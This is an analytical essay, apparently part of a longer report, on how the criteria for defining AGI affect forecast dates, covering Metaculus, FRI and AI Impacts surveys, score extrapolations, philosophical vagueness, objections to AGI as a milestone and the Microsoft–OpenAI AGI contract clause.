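The Metaculus median is the date by which forecasters collectively give a 50% chance that a qualifying system will have been announced. In August 2025, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. At another point in 2025, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2033. The table compares both questions at four dates.

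| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The forecast date for the harder question has come steadily closer, from 2040 to 2030. The date for weakly general AI has moved back and forth, and according to Manifold it was once as early as 18 October 2025. Between August 2025 and July 2026 it moved 16 months later, even though AI models improved a great deal in that time. One plausible explanation is that forecasters began to doubt that anyone would soon run the required tests or claim to have passed them. If so, the checklist is delaying the forecast date for reasons that have little to do with ability.

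In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the middle half of their probability for the arrival of weakly general AI between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The range could start in the past because the question resolves to the day a system's abilities were first publicly described, even if the judges accept it much later. So the forecasters gave about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced.

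The two medians were three years and two months apart. About 1,800 forecasters answered one question and about 1,900 answered the other. Many presumably answered both, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in criteria.

Another forecast on the same page shows how much the harder question's date may depend on its tests. Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by a median of 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians can't be added exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, it would be odd for superintelligence to arrive before the first general AI, unless a test like the model car delayed the date at which a system counted as general AI.

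### A definition based on professional work

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For its survey of April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

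1. It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This is a very demanding checklist, with occupations in place of cognitive domains. A system that beat excellent accountants at 95% of their tasks but excellent editors at only 85% of theirs would fail. A system that did everything well but cost $600 to do $100 worth of work would also fail. The institute compares systems with professionals' performance in 2025, so the human level won't rise as people get better tools.

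A footnote on the same page describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so readers who remember only the footnote will think the forecast is about a harder milestone than it is.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

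The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by an 80% chance that it does gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median expert on one question needn't be the median expert on another. The adjustment widens the gap with Metaculus, whose medians don't depend on such an assumption.

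The forecast is also about what the panel will say. If AGI arrived in 2045 and the panel took five years to agree, the correct answer would be 2050. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that an earlier question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario for 2030, so the answers may not have been probabilities. The AGI question avoids that ambiguity by asking for a probability.

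### Two wordings, one group of researchers

The best evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. It asked about two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour:** the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

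According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants got one version of the question and others got the other. Both groups came from the same survey, so neither the choice of forecasters nor the date can explain much of the difference. The table takes its figures for the survey's 2016 and 2022 editions, and the later dates for full automation, from Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. The 2047 date comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, while Manifold gives 2048.

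| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The researchers as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving by its date. They put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

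*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition requires only that machines "could be built". Some participants may have imagined whole professions disappearing, and the resistance that would cause, and so forecast adoption rather than technical feasibility. Whatever the reason, people who write criteria can't assume forecasters will work out what the criteria logically imply.

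The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Some gave probabilities for fixed years, while others gave years for fixed probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

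Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50 years. The year when the chance reaches 50% is later than any they were asked about, so it depends on the curve fitted to their answers. A constant annual chance that matches only the 30% answer puts it 97 years away. A Weibull curve, which lets the annual chance rise over time and can match both answers, puts it 82 years away, 15 years sooner. A date such as 2116 therefore shouldn't be taken literally, but choices of this kind are unlikely to explain a 69-year gap between two wordings.

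### Criteria, forecasters and dates

Metaculus's forecast of 2030 and the FRI's forecast of 2050 differ in almost everything that could matter, including the criteria, the forecasters, the survey date and whether they assume AGI arrives before 2100, so the whole 20-year gap can't be attributed to the definitions. Other comparisons hold more of these factors constant.

| Comparison | What mainly differs | Gap |
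|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023: every task or every occupation | Wording | 69 years |
| Metaculus, October 2026: weakly general or first general AI | Criteria | 3 years |
| FRI panel on AGI: experts or superforecasters | Forecasters | 3 years |
| FRI survey on eight-hour software tasks: experts or the public | Forecasters | 7 years |
| AI Impacts on every task: 2022 or 2023 | Survey date | 13 years |
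| Metaculus on first general AI: July or October 2026 | Forecast date | 2 years |

AI Impacts used the same wording in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the forecasts differed by 13 years. Part of that gap may reflect a change in the sample, which grew about fourfold and was recruited from six publication venues instead of two. Still, the size of the gap suggests that an old forecast with good criteria can be further off than a recent one with vague criteria.

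Superforecasters, experts and the public predicted when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on a benchmark by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. All three groups had the same test and pass mark, so the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public reflects their different beliefs about AI progress.

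Recent forecasts have generally been too cautious. The median expert in the FRI survey predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would take a human 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This suggests that the FRI survey's date may be too late partly because of who answered. It doesn't show by how much, since short-term errors may not carry over to a milestone decades away.

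FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares researchers who define AGI roughly as the point when most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost. It includes only people who have published at least two forecasts, so a change in someone's date mostly reflects a change of mind.

### A straight line through two AGI scores

Because the 2025 definition gives each system a number, it is tempting to extend the trend. The score rose from 27% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 57% for GPT-5 in August 2025, which is 30 points in 28.8 months, or about 1.04 points a month. On a straight line, the number of months from August 2025 until a model reaches a final bar of B% is

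(B − 57) × 28.8/30

Other curves fit the same two scores equally well. The score could grow by a constant percentage each month, or the gap to 100% could shrink by a constant percentage.

| Final bar | Straight line | Constant percentage growth | Shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | November 2027 | November 2026 | May 2030 |
| 90% | March 2028 | January 2027 | March 2032 |
| 95% | August 2028 | March 2027 | May 2035 |
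| 100% | January 2029 | May 2027 | Never |

With a straight-line extrapolation, raising the final pass mark from 85% to 100% delays the forecast date of AGI by only 14 months. With the pass mark fixed at 90%, the choice of curve moves the date by more than five years, so the method of extrapolation matters more here than the pass mark.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the trend for that ability is flat and gives no date for reaching any floor above zero. Extending the overall score in a straight line past 90% also assumes progress on memory that neither model has made.

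Memory retrieval and speed also did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, staying at four and three points. If each of the other seven domains keeps rising at its past rate until it reaches ten points, the total stops at 77% in October 2032, and AGI never arrives under this projection. Extending the total score from the same two profiles instead gives AGI in January 2029.

Neither result is a forecast. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so the data don't show how far real scores stray from it. Small grading errors also shift the date. If GPT-4 deserved three points fewer and GPT-5 three more, the line would reach 100% in April 2028. With the errors reversed, it would reach 100% in March 2030. And 12 of the 30 points came largely from adding images and sound, which a developer can do only once.

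A third score would at least test the line, which predicts about 70% for a model released in September 2026.

### A co-author's dates

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the 2025 definition, and Hiscott examine the missing abilities one at a time instead of extrapolating the total score. They sort the gaps by what closing them would require: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift comparable to the architecture behind today's language models. They think ordinary engineering will probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they expect to need a standard breakthrough and consider the most uncertain.

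Their evidence for steady progress is stronger in some areas than in others. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, a large gain but still far from the definition's pass mark of 90%. On IntPhys 2, where the pass mark is 85%, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They expect general improvements to raise this score too, but they cite no trend to support this. GPT-5 also hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, where the pass mark is under 5%, though they report that Anthropic's models did much better.

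Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. These estimates are his own, not those of the definition's 33 authors. In a note later added to his piece with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these estimates.

Khoja's final bar is lower than the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. A model that earned every point except the four for avoiding hallucinations would score 96%, so it would count towards his forecast even though it made up facts too often to meet the definition. A model could not skip memory storage entirely, because a score above 95%, counted in whole points, requires at least six of the ten points for memory storage. Under the later note's wording, "at least 95", five would be enough.

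Khoja and Hiscott wrote partly in response to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that AGI was about a decade away. They conclude that AI could meet the remaining criteria in their definition much sooner. But they acknowledge that Karpathy may have a different kind of system in mind, in which case both forecasts could be right.

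## Whether to draw a line, and on what grounds

Two people can agree on every score in a system's profile and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. More testing may not settle the matter, because "general" may have no exact boundary. Some researchers conclude that AGI is the wrong thing to aim at or wait for. Others would keep a line but measure something else, or would insist on setting the rules before seeing the results.

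### A vague word

"General" is vague in the way that "tall" is. A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres isn't, but no single millimetre separates tall men from the rest. The ancient argument called the sorites (from the Greek word for a heap) uses this fact to get from a true statement to an absurd one. With the AGI score from the 2025 definition, it goes like this:

1. A system that scores 100% is AGI.
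2. If a system with a given score is AGI, so is a system that scores one percentage point less.
3. Therefore, after 73 such steps, a system that scores 27% is AGI.

GPT-4 scored 27%, with zero for reasoning, so hardly anyone who accepts the checklist would accept the conclusion that GPT-4 is AGI. The argument also works upwards. If GPT-4 isn't AGI, and one more point never turns a system into AGI, then a system with full marks isn't AGI either.

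Denying the second premise seems to require an exact cut-off, such as 90% but not 89%. Some philosophers accept that there is one but say nobody can know where it is. Others say that truth comes in degrees. If "this system is AGI" is 0.9 true of a system that scores 90%, and so on down the scale, each one-point step is 0.99 true, and 73 small errors add up to a large one. Supervaluationists call a statement true only if it holds for every cut-off a competent speaker might reasonably choose. If those cut-offs range from 80 to 100%, GPT-5 (57%) is definitely not AGI, a system with full marks definitely is, and a system at 90% is borderline.

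A vague word can still have clear cases, and people can agree on a boundary for a practical purpose. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody's judgement changes overnight, because officials need a rule they can apply to everybody. Legislators chose that number, but 18 is much easier to defend than 8 or 40. This also answers part of Glass's charge that pass marks are arbitrary. Musser writes that anyone who draws a precise line around AGI has simply "decided enough is enough". He is right that the line is a decision, but a legislature or a court can have good reasons for making one.

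Unlike millimetres of height, the points in an AGI score are not interchangeable, as the system with amnesia shows. A minimum score for memory can therefore coincide with a real difference in what systems can do, whereas a final bar between 89 and 90% does not. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that choice by setting their final bar at 100%, but this only moves the vagueness to the individual pass marks, where somebody still has to choose between 84 and 85%.

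Vagueness doesn't explain every disagreement about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described concepts that people never stop disagreeing about because the words for them express approval as well as describe. Choosing a pass mark would not settle the dispute between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, for example, because they are not arguing over where to set it on a shared scale.

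### Objections to AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that crossing such a line would not matter much. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and it immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI. If a company declared that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act differently.

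Their main argument is that technology spreads slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to change the economy, because companies first had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. They expect AI to take decades too, whatever a model scores in the laboratory.

They also distinguish capability, which is a property of the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that people can choose to keep a system under human oversight, however capable it is. This distinction is useful but less clear for a system that is good at breaking into computers, since that capability could give it access nobody granted.

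Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- **Impact on the world.** OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work describes society as much as the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, however capable it is, if people don't let it run experiments on patients. Nobody can tell whether a system meets such a definition until it has spread through the economy.
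- **Internal workings.** Nobody can easily observe whether a system really understands the world, so researchers fall back on its behaviour, and developers can build systems that behave correctly without the understanding.
- **Behaviour in tests.** Developers build systems that beat the benchmarks but may not be useful for anything else.

Checklists are the last kind. The objection is fair, but it applies most strongly to using a checklist to predict economic effects, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim to do.

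A more basic problem is that a line can be useful without marking any sudden change. In most American states, it is illegal to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher. Drivers at 0.079% and 0.081% are about equally dangerous, but the police need a limit, and drivers can plan around it. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that AGI will not resemble a bomb, but they don't show that it would be wrong to attach consequences to a threshold.

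They concede that self-improving AI could speed up AI research and have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't measure self-improvement, and that a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. This is a good argument for drawing a separate line for each danger.

### Objections to AGI as a research goal

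Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as something to aim for. They describe six "traps" in setting research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging Bad Science.** Vague concepts lead to experiments whose results can't refute anything.
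- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** A definition looks purely technical but contains judgements about which abilities are desirable.
- **Goal Lottery.** Incentives, circumstances or luck decide which goal researchers adopt, instead of its merits.
- **Generality Debt.** Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized Exclusion.** The field leaves some disciplines and communities out when it sets its goals.

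A checklist makes "generality" less vague. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and whether it can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. A list of ten domains at least specifies which abilities a system needs and sets a test it can fail.

It does less about hidden values. As Reynolds argued, even equal weights are a judgement about what matters. A published total may also encourage companies to chase the top score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count the ARC puzzles among the attempts to make AI research more varied, but think media attention turns even these into another leaderboard. The misleading comparisons that followed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggest they were right.

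They recommend specific goals, a plurality of approaches and a wider range of people choosing the goals. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is more attractive than AGI but at least as vague, so someone would need another checklist to tell whether a project had achieved it. Their preference for specific goals fits with publishing a cognitive profile instead of a total. But anyone who needs to know whether a forecast has come true or a contract has ended still has to add a rule for deciding that from the profile.

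### Standards other than human likeness

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation and proposes that AGI should mean an artificial scientist. A machine would then qualify by doing a demanding kind of work, not by resembling an educated adult. This has an advantage over a sum of domain scores, because good grammar can't make up for a missing memory when the machine has to form hypotheses, plan experiments, remember the results and change course. Nobody has to choose weights for hearing or speed either, since those abilities count only if they help with the research.

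The criterion still needs a pass mark. A grader would have to decide how much help the machine may have and how original its work must be, since some scientists repeat standard experiments and others start new fields. Astra's work with people on prime gaps would be hard to grade for this reason. Most educated adults would also fail, so the criterion has the same problem as a checklist that most people fail. As the example of the medical researcher suggests, a system that isn't allowed to run experiments can't prove that it is good at them.

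Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills for tasks it wasn't prepared for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that his ARC puzzles may only measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. The weakness of an economic standard is that a machine may displace a worker because it is cheap, not because it matches human thinking. All of these standards come in degrees, so replacing the human standard with another still requires choosing a pass mark.

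### Rules fixed in advance

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* doesn't propose a definition of its own. It sets out a procedure for judging whether a definition is precise and stable enough to settle a public dispute over whether a system is AGI. The procedure rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. **Operationalisability:** whether independent testers could reproduce the result.
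2. **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth across domains that its authors fixed beforehand, or success at tasks the system wasn't prepared for.
3. **Autonomy:** whether the definition states if a system must set its own goals. A clear yes and a clear no both rate high, while silence rates low.
4. **Reference standard:** whether the definition says precisely whom or what a system must match.
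5. **Stability:** whether the authors record changes to the rules, apply them only to later results and keep old results interpretable.

It then applies the criteria to one example from each of five families of definition.

| Family and example | Operationalisability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: "better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
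| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Capability levels: Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric: the 2025 definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition: ARC-AGI-2 | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

This report doesn't total the ratings because a sum would hide the differences between them. The 2025 definition, which represents the psychometric family, rates high for operationalisability because it draws on a century of work on standardised tests. It rates only partial for stability because the weights, the adapted tests or the conditions for testing memory could still change.

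Two of the 2025 definition's high ratings are hard to reconcile with the framework's own rules. A definition should rate only partial for operationalisability if it leaves an important boundary unspecified, and the 2025 definition gives no figure for 51 of its 100 points. It should also rate only partial for its reference standard if the comparison group needs further demographic detail, as "a well-educated adult" does. If both ratings drop to partial, the 2025 definition rates no higher than Levels of AGI on any criterion, and lower on autonomy. One author chose and rated the definitions, and concedes that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree.

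A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who stands to gain from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the rules. For the 2025 definition, the audit finds no documented financial or contractual interest in any verdict, but the authors certify results with their own tests and there is no outside appeal. The audit gives no rating, since a definition isn't wrong just because its author benefits from it.

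The framework is most useful for assessing a claim that people often made between 2023 and 2025, that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. On the evidence of those years, the claim holds only if doing well on a chosen set of tasks is enough. It fails under the 2025 definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires systems to meet it across the whole profile of cognitive abilities. A company can therefore cite the "well-educated adult" standard while applying a much easier test than the definition does.

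### The Microsoft and OpenAI contract

When money depends on whether AGI has arrived, somebody has to decide whether it has. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's public definition was too vague to settle when that had happened. Until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI.

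In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies' 2023 agreement contained a financial test. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this test was added to the requirement to outperform humans, and that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

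The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a precise replacement for an everyday concept should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful and simple. The profit test is fairly simple and more exact than OpenAI's public definition, but it has almost nothing to do with general intelligence. A narrow system could earn $100 billion in a large market, and a general one would earn nothing if its developer gave it away. The test made sense for the investors, though, because it made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI and cut them off before paying them what it had promised. It still wasn't fully exact, because if the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, someone would have to estimate their future earnings.

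In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2026) announced new terms on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
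| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | The announcement doesn't mention them |

The October announcement gave the panel no criteria for judging AGI. Unless the private contract supplied them, its experts would have had to choose their own tests, comparison group and pass marks. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed, but they did not publish the definition.

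Under the April terms, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists. The companies' announcement doesn't say so, and the panel could still matter for the research rights if those terms survive.

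The companies haven't said why they dropped the clause, so we can't conclude that it was because nobody could define AGI. According to The Information, the immediate cause of the new negotiations was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The agreement now uses dates and a cap on payments, both of which an accountant can check, in place of a disputed concept.

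When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, he therefore didn't put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in question. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent the matter to the panel with those payments at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that declaring AGI has no implications for businesses was wrong about these two companies at the time. But the consequences came from the contract, not from a sudden change in what AI could do, so their main argument still holds.

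### Setting a line by the costs of error

Dates worked for Microsoft and OpenAI because the companies could specify directly who would pay whom and until when. A safety rule can't rely on a date, since a dangerous system might arrive earlier or later. Whoever writes the rule can instead choose the line by comparing the harm from setting it too low with the harm from setting it too high.

Let p be the probability that a system really has the ability in question. Let F be the cost of a false declaration and M the cost of missing a system that has the ability. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not declaring has an expected cost of pM. Declaring is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

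p > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the line is at 50%. The usual pass mark in the contrasting-groups method is based on the assumption that they are.

Suppose a safety agency and a company use the same test. The agency has to decide whether a model needs extra security, and the company has promised to give up a valuable licence when AGI arrives. To turn probabilities into scores, suppose also that, based on past systems, a system that scores s% has the ability with probability 1/(1 + e^((85 − s)/5)), so one that scores 85% has an even chance of having it. The costs in the table are invented.

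| User | Cost of a false declaration | Cost of a missed one | Probability required | Score required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agency | $10 million | $90 million | 10% | 74% |
| Company | $80 million | $20 million | 80% | 92% |

A system that scores 80% has about a 27% chance of having the ability. The agency should require the extra security and the company should keep its licence, although both agree about the score and what it shows. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly says that a rule for triggering protective action early can reasonably accept more false alarms than a rule for public verdicts.

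The cost estimates don't have to be exact. If a missed case would cost the agency $900 million instead of $90 million, its line falls from 74% to about 62%. That drop is considerable, but small for a tenfold error in the estimate. The curve that links scores to probabilities matters just as much, and nobody has published one for the AGI score.

The rule also requires that there be a fact one could get wrong. Someone who knows a man's exact height can't usefully be 27% sure that he is tall, because there is nothing more to find out. Similarly, if the agency has a system's whole profile, it gains little from asking how likely the system is to be "general". It can sensibly ask how likely the system is to break into a hospital's computers without help, while the company might ask whether a model can run its accounts for a month. The two would probably want different tests as well as different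 lines.

Where the line falls also depends on whose losses the formula counts. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could declare AGI by itself, but Microsoft would have borne much of the loss from a false declaration. If each company had counted only its own losses, OpenAI's board could have justified a very low line and Microsoft a very high one. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but its members would still have had to decide how to weigh one company's losses against the other's.
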